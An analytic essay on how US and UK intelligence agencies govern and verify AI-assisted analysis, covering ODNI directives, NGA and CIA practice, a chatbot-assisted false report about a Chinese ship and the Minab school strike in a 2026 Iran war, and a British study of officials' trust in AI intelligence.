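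Standard 206-01 also covers data that a company has bought or copied from someone else. The citation should give the original data's owner, where the data is held and what the company changed. Otherwise, an analyst might count two commercial feeds as independent when both resell the same social media posts. The standard is about open-source and commercial information, so its AI rules probably do not apply to a classified model that processes agents' reports. Under Directive 206, agencies are to ask ODNI to consider further guidance for new kinds of source.

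### What Directive 505 requires

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governs the AI that intelligence agencies build, buy or use. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. The directive makes staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI and says they must be able to review, challenge and reject AI findings when appropriate. This provision does not require anyone to examine a particular finding before release.

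Most of the directive's checks apply to the system rather than the individual report. Agencies must register their models, audit them periodically and test for unexpected changes in performance. They must also notify ODNI's chief AI officer at least 30 days before any planned change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Checks like these could have caught the fault in EMBERS. The statute on AI in the intelligence agencies, which Congress.wiki reproduces, also calls for guidelines on testing models against deliberate attempts to undermine them.

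Where relevant, Directive 505 requires agencies to design AI systems so that staff can follow the older Directives 203 and 206, and to keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency can omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect its sources and methods.

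Directive 505 largely exempts free public AI tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. Suppose an analyst asks a public chatbot to suggest explanations for unusual troop movements, then writes up the best one herself. Even if the chatbot substantially influenced her judgment, the directive does not require her to tell the reader she used it. The citation rules would require an endnote if her judgment depended on the chatbot's output, but she might reasonably think it depended on the evidence she found afterwards.

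These rules have apparently changed little since. In July 2026, Directives 203 and 206 and the AI citation standard were still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* showed no replacement for them or for Directive 505. Amendments to Directive 203 have made the official who hears complaints about biased analysis more independent and required annual training for analysts. An amendment to Directive 505 took account of President Trump's orders ending federal diversity programmes. None of the amendments describes how to verify a machine's judgment.

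### "Not touched by human hands"

In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the agency used its "machine-generated" label to acknowledge that a product had "not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the President to know this so that they could ask more questions. Software fills in the label from information about the product. An agency spokesperson told Breaking Defense that NGA could not release the template or its full text.

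Such a label is useful because readers learn that no analyst has checked the product for anything odd, but they don't learn how often similar products are wrong. As NGA has described it, the label could be the same for a detector that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time. The performance measures in the citation standard would help readers more than a statement about human involvement.

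She may also have trouble getting her questions answered. At a meeting in late 2024, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth described how he handled warning. Every morning at 8:45 he met with analysts, some of whom had been up all night, and questioned them about their latest products, always starting with what they did and did not know about the chance of nuclear escalation. A director can ask an analyst what else she considered and notice if she hesitates. If no analyst worked on a product, the director would have to question the engineers, who may know little about the country, or the software, which may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

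Labeling some products "machine-generated" may also mislead readers into assuming that a person carefully checked the rest. If agencies instead label everything that AI has substantially influenced, as Directive 505 generally requires, the notice may soon appear on nearly every report, and readers will learn little from it.

NGA does check the models behind its products. In *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth described an accreditation scheme with four levels:

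1. Evaluators look at a model's documentation, its training regimen and the qualifications of the people who built it.
2. They examine the data used to build it.
3. They compare its outputs with its inputs.
4. They apply a still stricter review, which Whitworth did not expect any model to reach for a while.

A model could therefore pass the first two levels before anyone had systematically compared its answers with the images. Whitworth (2025) announced the first two accredited models in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, but did not give their levels. One of them is used in NGA's part of Maven. This kind of accreditation makes good sense for detectors, because evaluators can collect thousands of images in which they know where the launchers are. To test forecasts of war, they would have only a few past cases.

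NGA has said little in public about checks on the labelled products. The known accounts do not cover whether anyone reviews a sample after release, how many errors they find, or whether anyone tells readers about corrections. In May 2026 Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), the agency was then finishing a framework that would cover its AI governance. Her phrase implies that people need not be involved in other decisions. The framework would have to specify which decisions those are and who makes that judgment before anyone has looked at the evidence.

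### The CIA's first AI report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One, the agency did this in 2025, when it had more than 300 AI projects. Other outlets described the report more dramatically. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that nobody was involved in writing it.

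These descriptions do not cover what people did before and after the writing. Someone may have chosen the subject, selected the source material or rejected earlier drafts. The published accounts omit the report's subject, its readers, the model used and who reviewed it, if anyone did. An "intelligence report" can mean raw reporting from a source or finished analysis, and the nine tradecraft standards apply only to analysis. A machine-written summary of one agent's message would be a much smaller step than a machine-written judgment about whether a country will go to war.

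Directive 206, which ODNI issued in 2015, defines a disseminated analytic product as one that an agency has "reviewed or validated". It does not say that a person must do this, and hardly anyone in 2015 would have thought it necessary to specify. If the CIA sent the report to readers outside the agency as finished analysis, a person or a machine must have reviewed or validated it for it to meet this definition.

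Ellis's plans for AI "coworkers" may matter more than the single report. Semafor reported that he expected them to be in all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, and that he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Ellis said people would still make the important decisions, but the assistants would help draft key judgments, the conclusions at the front of a report, which are often the only part a busy official reads.

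The assistants would also compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Software should be good at parts of this, such as finding a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence, a judgment without an endnote, or a "probably" in a report that otherwise uses "likely". A language model could also compare every claim with its cited source, which a busy human editor will probably not do. It would have more trouble detecting that a source was lying or that everyone had overlooked the right explanation.

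Correcting the form of every draft can also make mistaken judgments harder to find. Suppose that 10 drafts in 100 contain a seriously mistaken judgment, and that careless thinkers also tend to be careless about form. A check for formal faults stops 4 of the 10 bad drafts and 9 of the 90 good ones. Reviewers then know to look closely at 13 drafts, of which 31% are bad. If an assistant corrects the form of all 100 drafts first, the check stops none of them, and reviewers can no longer use formal faults to help find the 10 mistaken judgments that remain.

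### Speed and volume

The best argument for letting machines release some products unchecked is that people could not check them all. Whitworth said in his 2025 keynote that NGA received millions of detections a day. If that means two million, and a person spends one minute on each, checking them would take about 4,200 people working eight-hour days. NGA has about 16,000 employees. Bredenkamp (2026) told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If detections grew at the same rate, the agency would need at least 12,500 people to spend a minute on each.

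Automation can reduce errors as well as save time. Whitworth said that NGA's maritime safety office was handling 1,100 automated messages a day with 35% fewer data entry errors. He also said that a team of 20 soldiers had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Faster warnings are not necessarily accurate, but an unchecked warning that arrives in time could still be more useful than a carefully checked one that arrives after the attack.

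Martin's account of intelligence as delegation helps to explain why this is not necessarily reckless. A president relies on the service's training, its record and the knowledge that someone will answer for mistakes, rather than recounting the missiles in a satellite photograph herself. Likewise, a person should not have to repeat all of a machine's work, since there would then be little point in delegating it. But the agency needs grounds for trusting the machine, and these are much easier to get for observation than for interpretation.

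### Can current tradecraft validate a machine's judgment?

Debora Pfaff, a research professor at the National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that it cannot. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more information, she wrote, whereas generative AI takes part in the reasoning and can affect which questions they ask and which explanations they consider before there is a draft to review. She thinks existing policy does not establish how agencies should validate machine-sourced judgments, audit AI's influence or keep analysts from losing their skills.

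Pfaff's point about framing is the most persuasive. A reviewer could check every sentence of a report on whether an army will invade in the spring, find every endnote correct, and never notice that the AI assistant had suggested that question in place of a better one, such as whether the government would survive the winter. Pfaff also worries that AI will steer analysts towards the most common interpretation, and that junior analysts will learn less if they consult software instead of arguing with a mentor. In Grabo's experience, the people who were right in a crisis were often in the minority, so a tool that favoured the usual view could do real harm.

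Her claim that AI cannot think is less convincing. She adds that a language model, if asked, will explain why it cannot generate new knowledge, but that is weak evidence, and AI systems' recent results against expert forecasters make it weaker. Her argument about validation does not depend on whether AI can think, because a reviewer could still have no good way to check a conclusion from a machine that thinks very well.

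Pfaff probably also understates what the current rules can do. An analyst can test a machine's judgment against Directive 203 as she would a colleague's, by asking what the evidence is, what else could explain it and what would change the conclusion. Human judgment is not transparent either, and the agencies have never had a way to prove a forecast of someone's intentions correct. Machine analysis differs mainly in quantity. An assistant can argue well for five explanations in a minute, and a person may need a day to find out that four are wrong.

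She proposes five remedies, some of which the rules already partly cover.

| Pfaff's proposal | What the rules already require | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mark which parts AI contributed and describe the prompts | Notice of substantial AI influence; citation of AI tools in open-source work | A reader could see which judgments came from AI |
| Protect dissent, devil's advocacy and structured methods | Analysis of alternatives | Someone would have the job of arguing against the draft |
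| Use several AI models together with human judgment | Consideration of alternative views | Less reliance on one model's habits |
| Train analysts in AI's weaknesses | Training in analytic standards and in AI skills | Practice at finding confident errors |
| Keep audit logs, validation steps and reviews of mistakes | Periodic audits of AI systems | A way to trace a bad threat assessment to its cause |

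Marking AI's contributions is difficult. If an assistant proposes a judgment, the analyst rewrites it and the assistant edits the result, nobody can sensibly label the sentence as human or machine. A log of the exchange would be more informative, though few readers would open it. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Models that learned from similar text and were given the same reports could agree for the same bad reason, much as the KGB's officers did when they all worked from one list.

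The audit proposal looks the most valuable, provided that agencies review successes and false alarms as well as disasters. If they review only assessments that led to visible mistakes, they will learn little about errors that happened to do no harm and nothing about how often analysts correctly overruled the software.

### What a signature proves

Under all these arrangements, an agency can still identify an accountable person. Whitworth insisted in 2024 that a human commander remained accountable, and Directive 505 makes intelligence staff accountable. This is useful because someone who will answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it, and investigators know whom to ask. However, an official can be fully accountable for a report even if she had only four minutes to read it.

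Even before AI, human approval did not guarantee that a product met the standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade, and a CIA review led by Ellis agreed that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. Whether the original reviewers approved 19 products that broke the rules or later officials faulted some that did not, experienced people applied the same written standards and reached opposite conclusions.

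Analysts who think a superior has distorted their work can complain to an ombudsman. This safeguard weakens as software does more of the writing, because a superior can have it draft the judgment they want, and fewer analysts are in a position to complain.

How much a signature adds depends on how many errors the signer catches. Suppose again that 10 drafts in 100 contain a seriously mistaken judgment, and that she approves all the sound ones. If she stops 6 of the 10, then 4 of the 94 reports she signs are wrong, or about 4%. If she stops only one, 9 of 99 are wrong, or about 9%, compared with 10% if there were no reviewer. The signature looks the same to the recipient either way. An agency could test its signers by mixing a few drafts with known errors in with the real ones, and removing the planted drafts before release. It could also record which sources she opened and what she changed.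 A signature backed by that kind of record would give readers some reason to believe the report, in addition to showing who is responsible for it.

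## Two failures of checking in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That day an American missile hit a school in the southern city of Minab, apparently because a target database still listed the building as part of a naval base. Later that spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship based on an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had written the report with a chatbot's help, and officials discovered just before the boarding that it was wrong.

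Only the ship report was a machine-generated warning. At Minab, software helped organise and rank targets but did not forecast anything. Still, in both cases people had the job of verifying the information before anyone acted on it. Most of the public evidence about both cases comes from anonymous officials.

### The report on the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, drawing on four sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes their article at length, places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in the Pacific.

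The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military.

Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report only at that point. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

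Many outlets carried the story within days, but their stories repeated CNN's report and so do not corroborate it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story reports that it declined to comment. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, quotes a defence official's statement to the Daily Beast, which neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports. Four sources agree on the outline, which is decent evidence that something like this happened, but fewer sources support the details about aircraft and boarding parties.

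One source said that the report "almost started a war". That is harder to accept, because boarding a merchant ship is not an attack on China, and China would have had several ways to respond short of fighting. The Maritime Executive's prediction of a significant diplomatic incident seems safer. Still, armed sailors acting on a mistaken belief about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and nobody had planned for the crew to resist a boarding caused by a chatbot's error.

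### Where a check could have worked

Between the chatbot's answer and the planned boarding, people had at least five chances to catch the mistake.

| Stage | A check that could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer | Read the manifest and the intercepts behind it | The analyst did not notice the error |
| Drafting | List the sources and disclose the use of AI | AI put the answer into the usual format |
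| Release | Have a second person ask for the evidence | Unclear whether anyone did |
| Receipt | Look for a source that did not depend on the chatbot | Commanders treated the report as accurate |
| Before boarding | Re-examine the underlying intelligence | Officials found the error and stopped the operation |

The earliest check would have been the easiest, because the analyst was asking about particular intelligence and could presumably have opened it. Reading it might not have settled the matter, since smugglers mislabel cargo and some industrial equipment also has nuclear uses. But the analyst would at least have learned whether any document mentioned weapons components or whether the chatbot had added that detail. Passing on the chatbot's answer without reading the intelligence would be a clear case of automation bias, but the published accounts do not show how much the analyst read.

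Mixing public and secret material may have made the answer look better supported than it was. Suppose an intercept showed only that the ship's owner was anxious about a delivery, and a public website showed only that the owner had once dealt with an engineering firm. Neither would be evidence of nuclear components, but a chatbot could combine them into a plausible story, and a reader who saw that it drew on both kinds of material might think the two sources agreed.

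The base rate mattered too. If one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons and a chatbot misreads the records of one innocent ship in 1,000, about ten of every eleven ships it flags will be innocent, even if it never misses a real shipment. The flag would be more likely to be right if the analyst already had good reason to suspect this ship, but the accounts do not explain why anyone asked about it.

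Using AI for the formatting was probably more damaging than it sounds. Schuler reports that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had some reason to trust that format, because when only trained analysts wrote such reports, and usually needed a colleague's approval, a document that looked right had probably been through some checking. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds without any checking. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's raw answer, somebody might well have asked where it came from.

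A notice that AI had substantially influenced the report, which US rules on AI in intelligence generally require, would have restored some of that doubt. It would have been most useful to commanders, who had no other easy way to tell that AI had been used. The analyst worked for a Pacific headquarters, but the ship was in the Middle East, so commanders could also have asked for a second opinion from analysts at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations there. It is unclear whether anyone consulted them before the aircraft took off.

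### What stopped the boarding

Officials caught the error in an ordinary way, by going back to the underlying intelligence. The most important missing fact is what prompted them to do so. If somebody always re-examines the evidence before a boarding, the military had a safeguard that worked, though late. But if one official happened to find the report odd, a less suspicious reader may miss the next false one. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, which would make relying on luck more worrying.

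Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. But in the CNN passage that Raw Story quotes, the analyst wrote the report and unnamed officials discovered the problem. The Jerusalem Post probably misread CNN's sentence.

After discovering that a chatbot had helped with the report, officials still had to establish that the report was false, because AI-written reports can be true. They evidently concluded that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and one source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not learn what the ship was actually carrying. AFP's version, published in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), does not include the ship's destination either.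 Outsiders therefore have to trust the officials' correction, much as the commanders had trusted the analyst about the threat.

The slowness of the operation helped. Assembling a boarding party takes time, and a commander can recall aircraft, just as SAC's crews could shut down their engines in 1980. The boarding itself would have been a more conclusive check than any document, but far more expensive than reading the manifest.

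The tool remains unidentified. Ornedo reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government, and a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The type of tool matters because a government system with access to secret files might have kept a log of the documents it retrieved, which an investigator could use to find the step at which nuclear components entered the answer. Without such a log, the investigator might have little more than the analyst's memory and the finished report.

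The military had no single standard for verifying what AI tools produced. CNN's sources described a decentralised effort in which different organisations used different tools under different safety rules. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had launched a strategy to give all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive mentions an inquiry into the ship report, though the military may well have held one.

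### The school in Minab

The missile that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, according to Air Force Times. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts it at at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

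The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry.

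The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in data. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In this kind of failure, someone checked and got the right answer, but recorded it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

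Air Force Times describes early CNN reporting that was consistent with this. People briefed on the preliminary findings said CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The lost note would explain how the error survived until the war. On 7 July, CNN (2026) reported a different and more serious claim from three sources. They said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and had then approved some of the strikes, including the one on the school. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, recounting this report, adds that officials gave "expediency" as the reason.

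Commanders apparently never saw the 2019 note about this building. They did see these warnings and went ahead, but the warnings, as CNN described them, concerned the age of the data. Nobody has publicly claimed that a commander knew the target was a school.

A warning that a target's information is old is easy to dismiss because the information is usually still right. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 targets carry this warning, and that 2 of the 300 have become civilian buildings. A commander who dismisses every warning will be right in 298 cases, more than 99% of the time, and may conclude that the warnings are a nuisance. He will also have approved strikes on two civilian buildings. The warning doesn't identify those two, so it is useful only if someone re-examines all 300.

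Instead of checking all the targets at once, analysts could have started with the buildings nearest to homes and schools, or commanders could have postponed strikes on targets with outdated intelligence. A naval base would still have been there a few days later, though a delayed strike would have lost the element of surprise. The public reports do not show whether anyone proposed either option.

### Did anyone verify the target again?

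On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. They had still not received an official explanation when Air Force Times published its account later that month.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Planners choose a fixed site like the Minab compound well in advance and put it on a list that military lawyers scrutinise. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers check the targets again. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

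American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that a commander could not conceivably skip it on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

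A review of the paperwork might not have caught the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The new wall was already there when it was taken, but reviewers without an earlier picture would have seen only a building beside a naval base. Albergotti argues that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the building was a military target. That conclusion was reasonable in March, but if the July reports are right, it no longer holds for the commanders, because the warnings gave them a reason to doubt the information even though the warnings did not reveal the school.

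A fresh check could have been simple. Comparing a current image with an old one would have shown the wall and the separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. Reuters even found it in Iranian business listings.

### Were people or software to blame?

Early suspicion fell on AI, partly because the campaign was using so much of it. The military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the software company Palantir built on the Maven programme. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepts, suggests targets and helps staff choose weapons. It also includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, from CBS News, confirmed through two sources that American forces had used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon had not explained exactly how. American and Israeli forces hit more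 than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Albergotti's sources instead blamed intelligence staff, who they said had missed changes in the satellite pictures and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human team. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times likewise hoped for automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person.

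Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, similarly told Air Force Times that the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, but nothing published since contradicts his claim.

Some of the evidence against Maven is also irrelevant to the error at Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition in images. At Minab the military had the building's location right but was wrong about what it was for. Even a perfect object detector would not have corrected that error, because it would only have confirmed that there was a building at the coordinates.

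Others reply that software can weaken human checking even when it makes no mistakes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, so "mistakes will be made". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". Albergotti, too, acknowledges that reviewers may feel pressure to approve targets without enough time to vet them.

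The time available to check each target depends as much on staffing as on the software. Suppose 1,000 targets need another look in the 48 hours before a war, and each reviewer can work 24 of those hours. Forty reviewers would have about 58 minutes per target, ample time to compare two satellite images and search for a name. Four reviewers would have less than six minutes. If the software doubles the list and nobody adds reviewers, both figures halve. Albergotti does not give the number of reviewers, so outsiders can't tell which case was closer to the truth.

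Whitworth's comparison of 20 soldiers using Maven with an older targeting cell of more than 2,000 people looks less reassuring in this light. If it only measures how many targets each team can process, it leaves out the mistakes that the larger staff might have noticed while doing the work by hand. Perhaps they would have noticed few. Large teams have also bombed the wrong buildings, and O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

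The people who blamed human error seem to be right about the source of the mistake. Staff had about seven years to correct the entry after the analyst's note, and for nearly all of that time they were not under the pressure of a war with Iran. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, but he also called targeting a moribund career field. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

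Speed better explains what happened at the end. "Expediency" suggests that commanders thought they had no time to stop and check, and they would have felt this more strongly with 1,000 targets than with 50. But Feldstein was describing AI-supported targeting in general, and no published evidence shows how long anyone spent on the Minab entry or whether Maven showed it to them. A slower campaign might also have hit the school, since the naval base next to it was an obvious target.

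### An investigation without published findings

The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. It opened an independent investigation in March under a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings to the command in April. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still had not released them. An official told CNN that the causes needed further examination because the layers of mistakes went back years.

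A more routine check also stalled. After a strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, examine all available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider operation. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of CNN's reporting, nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although it almost always comes immediately after a noteworthy strike.

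CNN's sources disagreed about why DIA's review was delayed. One said that DIA could not conduct it during the independent investigation, which is a reasonable explanation because two teams can interfere with each other. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. The first explanation accounts for a delay of a month or two, but it is less convincing for July, three months after the investigator submitted his findings.

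Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a few officers see the interviews from the investigation, although the interviews could have helped other commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran. If the entry for one building in Minab was wrong because two databases did not exchange data, other entries probably had the same fault. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was not whether a human or a machine made the decision but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, he argued, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

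### One ship and a thousand targets

The two failures call for different remedies. The statement about the ship was new, and a reviewer could have tested it by tracing it to its source documents. The classification of the Minab building was old and presumably once correct, so tracing it back would have led to a genuine naval facility. A reviewer there needed to ask when someone had last confirmed the information. An AI label would have helped with the ship, but it would have been useless or even misleading at Minab, where people were responsible for the wrong entry.

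A chatbot introduced the error about the ship, and people caught it by reading. The error about the school came from people, though fairly simple software might have caught it. Requiring human approval for everything would have changed neither case, because humans did approve the ship report and the strike.

The officials who stopped the boarding had one decision to make, with an obvious risk of a confrontation with China. The commanders who approved the Minab strike had about a thousand, and this target was recorded as an ordinary building at a naval base. These differences make it hard to conclude that careful reading saved the ship and would have saved the school. People tend to look harder at a claim that is surprising or dangerous to act on, which gives some protection against a dramatic false warning but very little against a routine entry that is wrong. Two cases cannot prove this,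 but if it holds, it is a reason to spend some checking time on targets picked at random instead of leaving reviewers to follow their suspicions.

### Who oversees the Pentagon's AI

In 2026 GAO, which had audited NORAD's warning computers in the 1980s, examined the Pentagon's oversight of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported GAO's findings on 21 October. As of February 2026, the office the Pentagon had chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of the ten positions authorised for that work. Meanwhile, the January strategy was giving AI tools to three million people.

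Neither failure can fairly be blamed on the office's seven vacancies. Ten people could not have read every report written with a chatbot's help, and the entry for the school became inaccurate years before the office took on this work. But a small central staff could write a common standard for verifying AI output and check whether commands follow it. CNN's sources said that no such standard existed.

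The Pentagon was also cutting staff who study civilian harm and could study Maven's mistakes, while expanding the system's use. Politico reported, according to Air Force Times, that in February Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven, which speeds up targeting, an official programme and directed all the services to adopt it by September.

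Lewis pointed out that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. One of the easier features to build would be an alert when a target's coordinates match a school's published address.

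## A British study of how decision-makers treat AI-based intelligence

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, April 2024) examines how senior officials decide how far to rely on intelligence that they know came from AI. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship, by contrast, apparently did not know that a chatbot had helped to write the report. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which prepares assessments for ministers and senior officials, commissioned the study. It was carried out for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

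### Interviews and an exercise

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies talked through an invented election security crisis. The officials received assessments based on the output of an imaginary classifier (software that sorts items into categories).

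The officials questioned the classifier's output much harder than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could explain, and they asked for corroboration from sources people could interpret, such as public information and secret reporting. They were more willing to believe that AI had identified an event than that it had found the event's cause. They would have used the AI's findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

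This seems broadly sensible. If a classifier reports that 400 accounts posted the same message within a minute, someone can check this by looking at the posts, but the posts may not help much in checking a report that a foreign government ordered them.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A few asked how engineers had trained and tested the model and where others had used it. They led the conversation, and Hughes and colleagues found that this excluded less technical officials from parts of it. One official knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This is worrying even if the technical questions were good, because the official who knows most about machine learning may know little about the foreign government in question.

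The sixteen officials talked together in one room, so one forceful sceptic could have influenced everyone else, and their reactions can't be treated as sixteen independent results. The study describes no comparison group that received the same intelligence without the AI label. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Because the classifier's output was fictitious, there was no right answer to compare with the officials' reactions. Their distrust could have been algorithm aversion or reasonable caution about a source with no track record.

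### How British analysts express uncertainty

The failure of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq did much to shape the British system. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body for British assessments, had not properly reflected the limits of the evidence. The government responded by creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for analysts across government.

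Two of these standards can conflict when the source is an AI model. PHIA (2025) requires assessments to be "comprehensive", meaning that they use all available and relevant information, and "auditable", meaning that references show the evidence for each judgment. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach the first standard, because analysts would miss patterns in data that no person has time to read. But an analyst who relies on a model that nobody can explain may have trouble meeting the second.

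Analysts express probability with a scale called the Probability Yardstick, which differs from the American one. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these terms:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---:|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
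| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scale has gaps, so an analyst who read the figures literally would have no term for 22% or 52%. The gaps matter little when nobody has calculated the probability, since few people can tell a 20% chance from a 22% one. Analysts use words instead of numbers partly because most of their judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure would make them look too precise. A model's output is quantitative, but it can also be much less precise than it looks.

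British analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on how good the information is, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. PHIA says confidence can also indicate how easily a judgment might change, especially one about the future.

### From a model's score to a judgment

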